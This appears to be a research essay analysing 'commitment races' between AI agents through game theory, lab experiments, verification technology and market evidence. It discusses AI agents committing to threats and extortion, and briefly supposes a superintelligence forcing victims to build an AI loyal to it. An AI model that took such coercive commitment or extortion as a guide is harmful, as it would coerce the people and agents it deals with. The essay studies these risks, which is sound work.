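An agent that can't prove its commitment gains nothing from it and may cause a collision, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out her steering wheel when the other driver can't see. The benefit of committing early therefore depends on how well agents can verify each other's commitments and how many resources that takes.

The pie of ten gives a rough threshold for when committing is worthwhile. Suppose an agent commits to demanding 8. With probability *v*, the other agent learns of this and accepts 2. Otherwise the other agent asks for 5, the demands collide, and the committed agent gets −*c*. Committing yields 8*v* − *c*(1 − *v*) on average, while waiting yields 5, so committing is better only if *v* is greater than (5 + *c*)/(8 + *c*). The same calculation works for other demands.

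| Demand | Threshold if *c* = 0 | Threshold if *c* = 10 | Threshold if *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 83% | 97% |
| 9 | 56% | 79% | 96% |

The more destructive a collision is, the more reliable verification has to be. Modest demands also need better verification than large ones, because a demand for 6 does as much damage as a demand for 9 when the other side doesn't see it, and gains much less when the other side does. Poor verification therefore pushes agents towards large commitments or none, at least if the other side gives way to whatever it sees. Against an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule, even perfect verification doesn't make a large demand profitable.

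The other agent must also believe the commitment it sees. If it notices a commitment 95% of the time and believes what it notices 85% of the time, *v* is about 81%, which is just too low to make a demand of 8 worthwhile when *c* is 10. But an agent may give way without seeing a commitment. With *c* at 10, it does better by asking for 2 than for 5 once it puts the chance of a hidden commitment above 20%. A reputation for committing can therefore replace proof, and it benefits an agent even when that agent hasn't committed.

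### An imperfect view of the first move

Game theorists have studied an even more fragile case, in which the first mover needs the second mover to see its action, but the second mover can misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the slightest such error eliminates the first mover's advantage. The payoffs in his example are below, with the leader's listed first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, uses them to compute every equilibrium.

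| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is bold | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is modest | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two move at the same time, the leader does better by being modest, whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and resists, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader is bold. The follower then yields, because it gets 2 by yielding and only 1 by resisting, and the leader gets 5.

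Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader was bold, she treats any sign of modesty as an error and yields anyway. But then the leader can be modest and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where the leader is modest and the follower resists whatever she sees.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With a 1% error rate, the game also has an equilibrium in which the leader is bold 99% of the time. The follower yields when she sees a bold move. When she sees a modest one, it is equally likely to be real or an error, so she has no preference and yields about half the time. Because the leader is occasionally modest, the follower has a reason to pay attention.

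In this equilibrium the leader averages 4.99 with a 1% error rate and about 4.88 with a 10% error rate. Turocy calculates that the equilibrium exists as long as the follower sees the leader's move correctly at least 75% of the time. At 75% accuracy the leader still averages 4.5, half a point more than without any advantage.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens built a theory of equilibrium selection that selects the one favouring the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, tested many learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that small errors typically leave at least one of the original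 outcomes approximately intact, though this can fail when payoffs are unusual.

In some settings, no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome with perfect observation. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) gives an example in which a leader must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. A likely reason is that the leader has to be exactly indifferent between two moves, and the supplier can gain by changing the price slightly. An AI agent that had to rent its commitment device from a profit-seeking provider might be in a similar position.

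Bagwell's result hurts the first mover less in bargaining than in his own example. He showed that if the second player sees the first player's move with a small error, the game has the same pure equilibria as if both had moved at once. His example has only one, and it is bad for the leader. The pie of ten has two, and in one of them the agent that commits first gets 8. This outcome is still an equilibrium when the view is unreliable, but so is the reverse, so the first mover can no longer count on winning. Committing first then helps only if both agents expect the first to win.

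### What people did in the laboratory

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's claim on students in Berlin, using payoffs with the same structure. Each leader wrote a move on a sticker and sealed it in an envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips then decided whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside, and the follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Players met a new partner in every round.

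| Chance of a false signal | Bold leaders, first round | Bold leaders, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round when errors were common, but worse as the players gained experience. Followers treated the signal as the truth. In the sessions with errors, 7.5% of those who saw a bold signal resisted, compared with 10.4% of those who saw the bold move itself. Leaders noticed this and became bolder. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of signal quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

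These followers didn't reason in the way Bagwell assumes, but an advanced agent might. If an agent is confident that it can predict its counterpart, it has reason to dismiss surprising evidence about what the counterpart did. Huck and Müller also suggest, more importantly for races, that players may use the order of moves to judge which equilibrium to expect, and settle on the one that favours whoever went first. If AI agents learn the same convention from people, committing first would be an advantage even when verification is poor.

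### When looking has a price

Some commitments are perfectly visible to anyone who inspects them, but inspection takes money, computing time or access. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found that even a tiny observation cost has much the same effect as a tiny observation error. If the follower already knows what the leader will do, she won't spend anything to check, and if she doesn't check, the leader can't influence her.

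Mixed strategies can again preserve the leader's advantage from committing. In Bagwell's game, suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the leader is bold 90% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and yields without looking the other half. The leader's average payoff is 5, the same as if the follower could look without any loss.

This works only if the leader is unpredictable, and some leaders can't be. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, study contests such as lobbying, where each side chooses how much to spend and more spending raises its chance of winning. The first lobbyist has a single best level of spending and always chooses it. The second can predict this and never pays to observe it, so any observation cost, however small, eliminates the advantage of going first.

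In their tournaments, however, the first player keeps the advantage, because the result of the first move depends partly on luck. A long jumper who goes second, for example, can't work out in advance how far the first one jumped, so it is worth paying a little to find out. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the negative result to many standard models of competition between firms, but also finds that commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that the same happens in contests if the second player can choose how precise a signal to buy.

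Private information has a similar effect to luck. Morgan and Várdy cite work by Maggi showing that commitment may keep its value when the leader knows something the follower doesn't. Two AI agents from different developers will often be in this position, since neither knows exactly what the other wants. They would then have a reason to check what the other had done, even if each could reason perfectly about the other.

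In the pie of ten, an agent should be willing to give up a lot to check whether its counterpart has committed. If *c* is 10 and the agent puts the chance of commitment at 20%, it averages 2 without checking, whether it asks for 5 or settles for 2. If it checks first, it can ask for 5 when the counterpart hasn't committed and settle for 2 when it has, which averages 4.4. Checking is therefore worth 2.4, nearly a quarter of the pie. At a 5% chance of commitment, it is worth 0.6. Agents in a dangerous dispute are therefore unlikely to be put off by what they must give up to check, unless they worry about how the other side will react to being checked.

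### Simulating the other side

An AI agent is a program, so someone with a copy can run it and see what it does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analysed games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. They found that simulation can make both players better off when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but that in some games it makes both worse off.

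A made-up example shows how simulation can help. Alice can hire an AI for a job. If it does the job honestly, each gains 5. If it cheats, she loses 5 and it gains 8. Without simulation, she expects it to cheat and doesn't hire it, so both get nothing. If she can pay 1 to simulate the AI and see what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which it cheats 20% of the time and she simulates it three eighths of the time. She then averages 3 and it averages 5. If the price of simulation falls to 0.1, the AI cheats only 2% of the time.

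Simulation is less attractive to a bargainer. Suppose an AI knows that its counterpart will simulate it and then ask for whatever is left of the pie. The AI can decide to demand 8, and the counterpart will have used computing power only to end up moving second. This is Kokotajlo's point about logical time, with the computing power that simulation takes also counted.

### Refusing to look

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought that refusing to look might remove the temptation to commit, because if both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the steering wheel. The reader then suggested also giving each driver a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. The drivers are then back in ordinary Chicken, but without the temptation to commit.

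Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a scanner loses to a driver with a blindfold and no scanner. The scanner lets its owner react, so the other driver can hold course and expect him to swerve. The better choice of equipment depends on what each driver expects the other to choose, and they can still crash if both wrongly expect the other to keep a scanner. The reader answered that a blindfolded driver can still swerve, and that giving up the scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it.

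Kokotajlo and the reader also discussed agents that interact only by simulating each other. The reader thought either agent could end the interaction by declining to simulate the other. Kokotajlo pointed out that the other agent could still simulate the one that declined. An agent that refuses to simulate the other is committing to act on its existing beliefs, hoping the other will notice and adapt.

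Kokotajlo's point holds up well, because a blindfold needs verification just as a demand does. Suppose an agent's counterpart will commit to demanding 8 unless it knows that the agent can't see its demand. An agent that looks gets 2. An agent that blinds itself gets 5 if the counterpart notices, which happens with probability *w*, and −*c* if it doesn't. Blinding itself is worthwhile only if *w* is greater than (2 + *c*)/(5 + *c*), which is 40% when *c* is 0 and 80% when *c* is 10. These thresholds are a little lower than the ones for demanding 8, which favours the defender. But a blindfold is harder to prove than a demand, because the agent has to show that it has no channel left for learning the other side's demand, rather than show a single fact.

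*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) tested such blindfolds at the University of Copenhagen. Pairs divided 100 points in each of 15 rounds, with changing partners. One player made a demand, then the other did, and both got nothing if their demands totaled more than 100. In one version, the second player could first bind himself not to see the demand, and the first player would know if he had. Theory predicts that he will bind himself and get half, because a player who looks has to take whatever is left. In two other versions, the first player didn't know whether the second would look, and theory predicts that the second player will look.

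In every version, players learned to do what theory predicts, but they took much longer to learn to avoid information than to use it. Poulsen attributes this to a habit of thinking that information is always good. The experiment supports the claim that deliberately avoiding information works as a commitment when the other side can see it. It gives less reason to expect that agents would do this well in one large bargain without practice.

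### What agents can prove about themselves

Four kinds of technology might let AI agents verify each other's commitments. They differ in cost, and even more in how much of a commitment they can prove.

*Attested hardware* is a processor with a secret key that it uses to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Another party can check the signature and compare the software's digital fingerprint with the one it expects. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured the performance overhead of running language models in the protected mode that such statements rely on. It was below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models. Expense is therefore hardly an obstacle, but trust may be, because the checker has to trust the manufacturer, and the agent making the commitment, or its owner, may have physical control of the machine.

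Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip. They can show that a particular output came from a particular model without revealing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported a method that proves one complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary run of such a model takes seconds, so making the proof takes far longer than running the model, while the other party has only a small file to check. Later systems may well be faster, but leading models are much larger.

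Both methods identify the program, but neither shows what it will do when it receives a demand it has never seen before. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a trained model, are trying to find out. Interpretability has no overhead figure comparable to those of the other two methods, since it doesn't produce a certificate that a rival could check. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty for an agent that wants to respond to another's policy. The policy consists of millions of numbers with no clear structure, and quite different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Feeding one network's parameters into another would take an extremely large amount of computation, and it isn't clear how the second network should interpret them.

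One proposal is for agents to write their policies as ordinary source code, which a language model can read. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and improves it using the results of play and tests for errors. This reportedly works in several simple coordination games and in a cooperative task where agents move around a grid collecting food. The agents in these tasks mostly want the same thing, so they have no motive to write misleading code.

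Code of this kind is one form of *auditable instructions*, and the written brief that tells a language model how to negotiate is another. Reading either takes little effort. But a brief binds an agent only as far as the model obeys it, so the reader still has to know how the model behaves. Source code does fix the agent's behaviour, but working out what the code will do can be hard. Lin and colleagues cite *Rice's theorem*, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. For this reason they treat language models as approximate interpreters, and a clever opponent could hide something that an approximate reading would miss.

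Rice's theorem is about programs in general, but many particular programs are easy to check. For example, anyone can verify that a ten-line program refuses every offer below 8. An AI could use a large, opaque model to negotiate and put the commitment itself in a short program that controls the money. This works for anything a program can control completely. It works less well for a promise to fight, to stay out of a market, or to treat a third party fairly, because somebody or something has to interpret the promise at the time.

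A proof about one program also doesn't show what people or other programs around it will do. Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay imagined a driver who throws out her steering wheel but has a friend standing by with a spare. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a rival might verify one copy and then face another. To be convincing, an agent would have to prove that nobody else can undo its commitment, and a signature from a single chip can't prove that.

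### Smart contracts and the order of commitments

Smart contracts avoid many of these problems. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Anyone can read it, and its creator can't stop it unless the code includes a way to do so. This makes it easy to bind oneself and to check that others have done the same, so smart contracts are a useful preview of what happens when verification is no longer the obstacle.

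In the slides *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, Xinyuan Sun of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots says that a commitment device must enforce what the players chose and make it common knowledge that it will do so. A blockchain does both, but only once per *block*, a batch of transactions processed together. On the Ethereum blockchain, a new block appears about every 12 seconds. The device does not control what happens between blocks, and fast trading programs already compete in that interval to profit at the expense of slower users.

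One of Sun's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Kim and Don. Each gets 1 if they betray each other and 2 if they cooperate. Kim could use a contract to promise cooperation in return for cooperation, and both would get 2. But if contracts can also require payments, Kim can commit to cooperate only if Don cooperates and pays him 1. Don gets 1 whether he accepts or not, so Kim can keep the entire gain and get 3. If Don had published his contract first, he could have gotten the 3 instead.

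This is a *Stackelberg attack*, named after the economist who first modelled a firm that moves before its rival. The attacker publishes a contract that responds to what the others do, including any contracts they publish later, so that their best reply is to give the attacker what it wants. Everything in the attack is visible and enforceable, and the order of the contracts decides who gains. Adding a few coins to Kim's terms would give Don a positive reason to accept, as the offer of 2.1 did in the earlier example of programs that divide a pie.

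Since order matters so much, whoever controls the order can charge for it. Sun extends the example to include the operator who decides which contract takes effect. Kim and Don together can make 2 without the device and 4 with it. The only division that no group of the three could improve on by acting on its own gives Kim 1, Don 1 and the operator 2. The operator takes the whole gain from commitment, so Kim and Don are no better off than they would be without the device.

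Something similar would happen with the pie of ten. Being first is worth 8 and being second is worth 2, so each agent would pay up to 6 for first place. If they bid against each other, the winner pays about 6, which leaves each agent with about 2 and the operator with the rest. The agents race as hard as ever, but they don't collide, because only one contract can come first and the other agent sees it before choosing. Reliable ordering replaces the risk of a destructive collision with a transfer of wealth to the operator. An agent might still object to ending up with 2 instead of 5, but the race is much safer for everyone else.

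The protection depends on both agents using the same record. If they publish on different blockchains and don't read each other's until later, each contract can be first in its own record, and then the agents collide. Operators could also keep contracts secret until a deadline and then reveal them all together. That would remove the advantage of committing first, but the agents would again be choosing simultaneously and could make large demands that conflict.

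### Figures that would make a race likely

Agents will race to commit only if both can prove their commitments. Suppose *c* is 10, agent A can convince B of a demand for 8 with probability 95%, and B can convince A with probability 60%. If the other side doesn't commit, committing brings A an average of 7.1 and B only 0.8, while waiting brings each of them 5. A will commit and B won't, so there is no race. If B can also prove that it is blindfolded with a probability of only 60%, a blindfold won't protect it, because that requires 80%. The large difference in transparency then produces an unequal bargain. If B could convince A with probability 95% too, both agents would have a reason to commit first.

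Delay also matters, because B may commit before A's proof arrives, not knowing that A has committed. Let *r* be the chance of this. By the same calculation as for the original pie-of-ten table, committing is better for A only if *r* is less than 3/(5 + *c*), or 20% when *c* is 10. Suppose B has a 1% chance of committing in any given minute. Over a 15-minute proof, *r* is about 14%, and A commits. If the chance is 2% a minute, *r* is about 26%, and A does better to wait. With a 12-second delay, *r* is below 0.5% in both cases, so the delay no longer deters commitment.

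The danger is greatest when agents overrate their own proofs. If A believes that B will see and accept its demand 95% of the time, but the true figure is 60%, A commits and averages 0.8. Two agents that both make this mistake will often collide. The forecasting test described earlier would expose the error if agents also had to predict how often a counterpart will notice and believe their commitments.

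The order in which verification methods improve may matter more than how much effort verification takes. Fixed demands are easy to prove, because a very short program can contain one. The more flexible commitments that might prevent collisions are harder to prove, because agents would often need to verify how a learned model would behave in situations that never arise. If agents can easily prove fixed demands first, there could be a period when they can make commitments that collide but can't yet prove the flexible ones that would avoid this. Researchers could measure this gap by testing how reliably one agent predicts another's response to unfamiliar offers, given full access to its code and instructions. If such predictions were right well over 90% of the time, even against agents trained to mislead, verification would do more to prevent races than to cause them.

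## Whether committing first pays more or less as capability grows

Good verification lets an agent commit early, but the agent still needs a reason to do so. *First-mover value* is how much more an agent gets by committing first than by bargaining when neither side has committed. In the pie-of-ten example it is 3, because the agent gets 8 instead of 5. Researchers can measure this difference for any pair of agents.

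Whether the advantage of committing first grows with capability depends on what "capability" means. An agent's *absolute capability* is how well it predicts, plans and acts, while its *lead* is how much better it does these things than the other party. If two agents both become ten times faster, each gains a lot of absolute capability but no lead over the other.

In the earlier example, an agent can commit now and get 7, or think for another day and get 8, unless its rival commits first and leaves it with 2. It commits now if it thinks the chance of its rival committing first is above one sixth. Suppose each agent puts that chance at 30%, so both commit now. If both become ten times faster, each needs only a tenth of a day to think, but its rival also acts ten times sooner, so the chance is still 30% and both still commit now. If only one becomes faster, the chance that its rival commits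 during that tenth of a day is about 3.5%, so it can take the time to think, while the slower agent must commit at once or expect to come second.

Capability also affects how much an agent loses through haste. If the value of its hasty commitments rises from 7 to 7.9, it hurries whenever the chance of being beaten is above one in sixty. It then hurries more often but makes better choices when it does. If hasty commitments are worth only 5, because the problem has become harder, it hurries only when that chance is above one half.

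### Games in which it pays to wait

Moving first isn't always an advantage. Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, with two identical players, the leader does better than the follower if a bolder move by one makes the other back off, and worse if it makes the other bolder too.

Two made-up markets illustrate this. In the first, two firms with no production costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one commits first to producing 6, the other's best reply is to produce 3. The price is then 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9.

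In the second market, the firms choose prices, and the number of units each sells is 4 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 16. If one commits first to a price of 6, the other's best reply is 5. The leader then sells 3 units and earns 18, while the follower sells 5 and earns 25.

| | Both choose together | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
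| Firms choose quantities | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Firms choose prices | 16 | 18 | 25 |

First-mover value is 2 in both markets, but the firms have a reason to race only in the first market. In the second market, each firm would rather let the other go first. So a race also requires that the first mover do better than the second mover. Dividing a pie is like choosing quantities in this respect, because a larger demand from one side leaves less for the other.

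When the follower does better, both sides may wait too long to commit. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, model two firms deciding when to enter a market where the second to enter benefits from the first one's efforts. Each firm waits, hoping to follow the other, so they enter much too late.

Private information can also turn leading into a disadvantage. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, returned to firms that choose quantities, but assumed that each knows something about market demand that the other doesn't. The leader's output reveals what it knows, so it produces less to make demand look low. The follower usually works out the truth anyway, and does better than the leader in a wide range of cases. An AI agent that commits to a bargaining demand may similarly reveal how much it wants a deal.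 A buyer and seller who are both unsure of the fair price may also each want the other to name one first.

### Who gains from the order of payment promises

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) compares the possible orders of commitment in a single model. An adviser knows a fact that a decision-maker doesn't, such as whether a broken appliance is worth repairing. The adviser makes a recommendation and the decision-maker acts. Before the adviser learns the fact, either party can commit to payments that depend on the fact and the action, such as a shop's refund guarantee or a customer's tip for a successful repair. Either party can also commit to destroying some of its own money after certain outcomes.

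One of Geffner's examples has two equally likely situations. The payoffs are below, with the adviser's first.

| | Action X | Action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Situation 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The adviser always wants X, so its advice is useless and the decision-maker always chooses X. The next table shows what each party in this example can get on average in equilibrium, based on Geffner's theorems.

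| Who commits | Adviser | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 2 |
| Adviser first | 4 | 2 |
| Decision-maker first | 0 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Both together (one possible outcome) | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, each party promises to destroy some of its own money if the decision-maker chooses X in situation 2. These promises give the adviser a reason to recommend Y in that situation and the decision-maker a reason to listen. Each promise is the best reply to the other, and nobody destroys any money, but the total still falls from 6 to 5.

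The adviser's first-mover value here is zero, since it gets 4 whether it commits first or nobody commits. It may still want to hurry, because it could end up with nothing if the decision-maker commits first. An agent can therefore join a race purely to protect itself.

In another of Geffner's examples, the parties disagree in both situations. The party that gets its way receives 3 if it is the adviser and 2 if it is the decision-maker, and the other receives nothing. If the adviser commits first, it averages 1.5 and the decision-maker averages 1. If the decision-maker commits first, the adviser averages between 1.5 and 2, and the decision-maker between 1 and 1.5. The adviser does at least as well on average when the decision-maker commits first, so it has no reason to race.

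Computing power matters more to the adviser than to the decision-maker. Geffner proves that finding the adviser's best fixed promise is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. When there are only two actions, the decision-maker's best promise is easy to compute. An adviser that commits in a hurry may therefore give up more than a decision-maker would. The computational difficulty disappears if the adviser can commit to a lottery over several promises and keep the result private.

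### Why the gain might grow

Besides the weaker retaliation and reputation effects described earlier, *The Commitment Races problem* gives another reason to expect AI agents' commitments to differ from people's, which is that an AI could bind itself easily. A person can't decide one morning to devote his life to revenge. Kokotajlo notes that even the fictional swordsman Inigo Montoya did so only after his father was murdered, while an AI could just alter its code. He also tells of a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who luckily couldn't make the threat binding.

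One reader replied that an agent that can bind itself should be far more hesitant to commit than a person, because it would actually be giving up its future choices. Kokotajlo doesn't think this caution would outweigh the pressure to commit early.

The effect of being able to make larger threats is less obvious. Suppose each of two agents can commit both to harming the other by *h* unless the other pays it just under *h*, and to refusing any such demand from the other. An agent that carries out its threat loses *k*, including from any retaliation. If only one agent commits, it gains about *h* and the other loses about the same amount. If both commit, each loses *h* + *k*. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits with probability *h*/(*h* + *k*).

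| Harm *h* | Cost *k* | Chance that each commits | Chance of collision | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 25% | −5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 25% | −50 |
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 6% | −2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 83% | −9.1 |

Raising *h* and *k* tenfold raises both first-mover value and losses tenfold, but the agents don't commit more often. They commit more often when carrying out a threat hurts the threatener less relative to the target. So of the reasons on Kokotajlo's list, the difficulty of retaliating against some AI agents adds the most to the temptation to commit.

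More capable agents may also be able to extract more through threats. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people who exploit others today have to keep their victims alive and working and watch for rebellion. A superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed this was an important difference from human history, but he still expected AIs to form a fairly stable society.

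### Why the gain might shrink

Capable agents could reach a compromise before either commits, but greater speed helps them do this only if bargaining speeds up more than committing does. If a bargain takes a hundred messages and a commitment takes one, agents that speed up both equally can still commit before they finish bargaining.

An agent that foresees a conflict can avoid it by yielding. This preserves the value that the conflict would have destroyed, but it also rewards the rival that committed. Better foresight can therefore make conflict rarer while increasing the advantage of committing first.

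An agent that refuses to yield makes it less valuable for others to commit first, because a large demand is worth making only if the other side gives way often enough. Kokotajlo thinks capable agents will tend to develop this resistance, since an agent that understands commitment races has a reason to stop always giving in.

Early evidence from language models offers this argument little support. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of studies that compare models with people, cites work by Kitadai and colleagues on the ultimatum game. They found that agents with greater reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution than to how people play. In that solution, the responder accepts any positive offer, however unfair.

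If stronger models do accept more unfair offers, moving first becomes more valuable as capability grows. Suppose responders reject an offer of 2 out of 10 half the time. Demanding 8 then earns the proposer an average of 4, which is worse than asking for 5. If they reject it only 10% of the time, demanding 8 earns an average of 7.2. But Kitadai and colleagues published in 2024, so their result is weak evidence about current models. Also, a responder in the ultimatum game can't commit in advance to refusing.

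Another experiment suggests that models may learn to think further ahead without learning to adapt. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In one game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, so a good player must reason about what others think others will guess. Teo concludes that the number of steps a model reasons through depends on its size. But in a repeated game about contributing to a shared fund, models of every size failed to revise their beliefs about the other players as the rounds went on. An agent like this might foresee a typical rival's commitment but fail to respond to an unusual one. The paper is a working draft on small models, and its games include no way to commit.

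### When one side is much stronger

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought that raw power would matter more than bargaining skill, because nobody can extort more than the harm they can threaten. On this view, a strong agent has little to fear from a weak one and little need to bargain with it, so extortion matters only between agents of similar strength, or when destroying things is much easier than creating them.

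A made-up example shows how far this holds. Suppose A and B can either split a pie worth 10 or fight over it. The winner of a fight takes the whole pie, but each side loses *f* by fighting. Neither will accept a share worth less than it expects from a fight. If neither commits, they settle in the middle of the range that both would accept. If one commits first, it gets the share in that range that is best for it.

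| A's chance of winning | A's share if *f* = 1 | First-mover value | A's share if *f* = 4 | First-mover value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 to 6 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 to 10 | 1 | 5 to 10 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 9 to 10 | 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 2 |

The damage from fighting determines how wide the range of settlements both sides prefer to a fight is, and power mostly determines where that range lies. Even an agent that is certain to lose a fight can double its share from 2 to 4 by committing first, if its opponent would lose 4 in winning. Such an agent gains almost nothing by committing first when the stronger side can win with almost no damage to itself.

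Kokotajlo agreed that raw power is generally more useful than bargaining power, and that one AI might get so far ahead on Earth that bargaining would hardly matter there. But he replied that acausal bargaining would be a concern even then, and that agents able to commit would still be under pressure to do so early.

### When the better predictor loses

Being better at prediction can be a disadvantage. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game devised by Slepnev in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The AI is updateless and can simulate the person completely.

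The person can't simulate the AI, but he knows that it is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1. So he writes 9, and the AI writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction can harm an agent.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for this to work. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post, considers a smaller version in which the numbers may total at most 3. The simpler player can safely ask for 1, or ask for 2 and get nothing if the predictor fails to foresee it. Asking for 2 is better on average if the predictor is right more than half the time. In the original game, writing 9 is better on average than a safe 5 if the AI writes 1 more than five ninths of the time.

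The AI will write 1 only if it foresees that the person will write 9 and chooses to give way. Greater capability makes it more likely to foresee the 9 but needn't affect whether it gives way. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's rule would foresee the 9 but give way slightly less than five ninths of the time, so the person would gain nothing by writing 9.

A reader of the post suggested that the AI could instead turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. That works only if the person learns of the change before he chooses. Since he can't simulate the AI, he may still expect it to give way, and then both write 9 and get nothing. His ignorance therefore protects him, much as a blindfold protects a player in Chicken.

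Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had discussed the same difficulty with Yudkowsky online in 2009. Yudkowsky held that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always choose to use less. Dai replied that if an agent reasons this way, similar opponents may also decide to use less. An opponent that can't simulate the agent may also not trust that it held back. An agent that really has little computing power, and whose opponent knows this, avoids both problems and seems to move first.

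Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that agents would compete to be stupider. He thought that if two agents both want to move first in logical time, probably neither will. He also argued that an agent can choose which predictions to respond to, for example by accepting fair offers and ignoring threats. But he acknowledged that his theory didn't yet explain how to determine the logical order of decisions.

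Dai also gave an example in which one agent's superior computing power hurts both. Two similar agents might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. If one can work out the other's move exactly, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that move, so it defects. The weaker agent expects this and defects too.

The simpler agent gains only if it expects the predictor to foresee its choice and give way, and the predictor treats that choice as settled. The game must also be one in which responding is a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors responding is an advantage, so the better predictor wins.

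### Speed in real and simulated markets

Online shops provide some evidence about what happens when one side can respond faster. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay studied hourly prices from five large online retailers. Some retailers could change their prices far more often than others, and the faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

A shop that changes its prices once a week has in effect committed to them for that week. The slower shop therefore leads and the faster one follows, as in the price-setting example where the firms earn 18 and 25. The faster retailers charged lower prices than the slower ones. In a simulation, Brown and MacKay estimated that the faster pricing technology raises prices by about 5% and profits by about 10%, compared with all shops setting prices at the same time. In this kind of market, a firm invests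 in better technology to move second. But both firms benefit when prices rise, whereas agents dividing a pie have opposed interests.

*Magentic Marketplace*, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, simulates a market where some AI agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

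Sellers have a reason to hurry when buyers accept the first offer without comparing it with others, but a quick offer isn't a commitment. The first seller can still change its terms, and its advantage doesn't depend on a rival giving way. If more capable buyers wait for several proposals, the advantage of offering first should shrink, even if commitments become more valuable.

### Which trend would favour which side

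Researchers could measure how much an agent gains by committing first by having pairs of models bargain over a fixed sum under three rules: neither can commit, one commits first, or both commit at the same time. Comparing equally capable pairs across model generations would show the effect of absolute capability, and pairing models from different generations would show the effect of being more capable than the other agent.

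Kokotajlo's concern would gain support if first-mover value and the first mover's advantage over the second both rose among equally capable models. Yudkowsky's view that committing first has no benefit would gain support if newer models refused a demand for 8 so often that it brought less than 5 on average. If the second mover began to do better than the first, the likely problem would be that agents delay committing.

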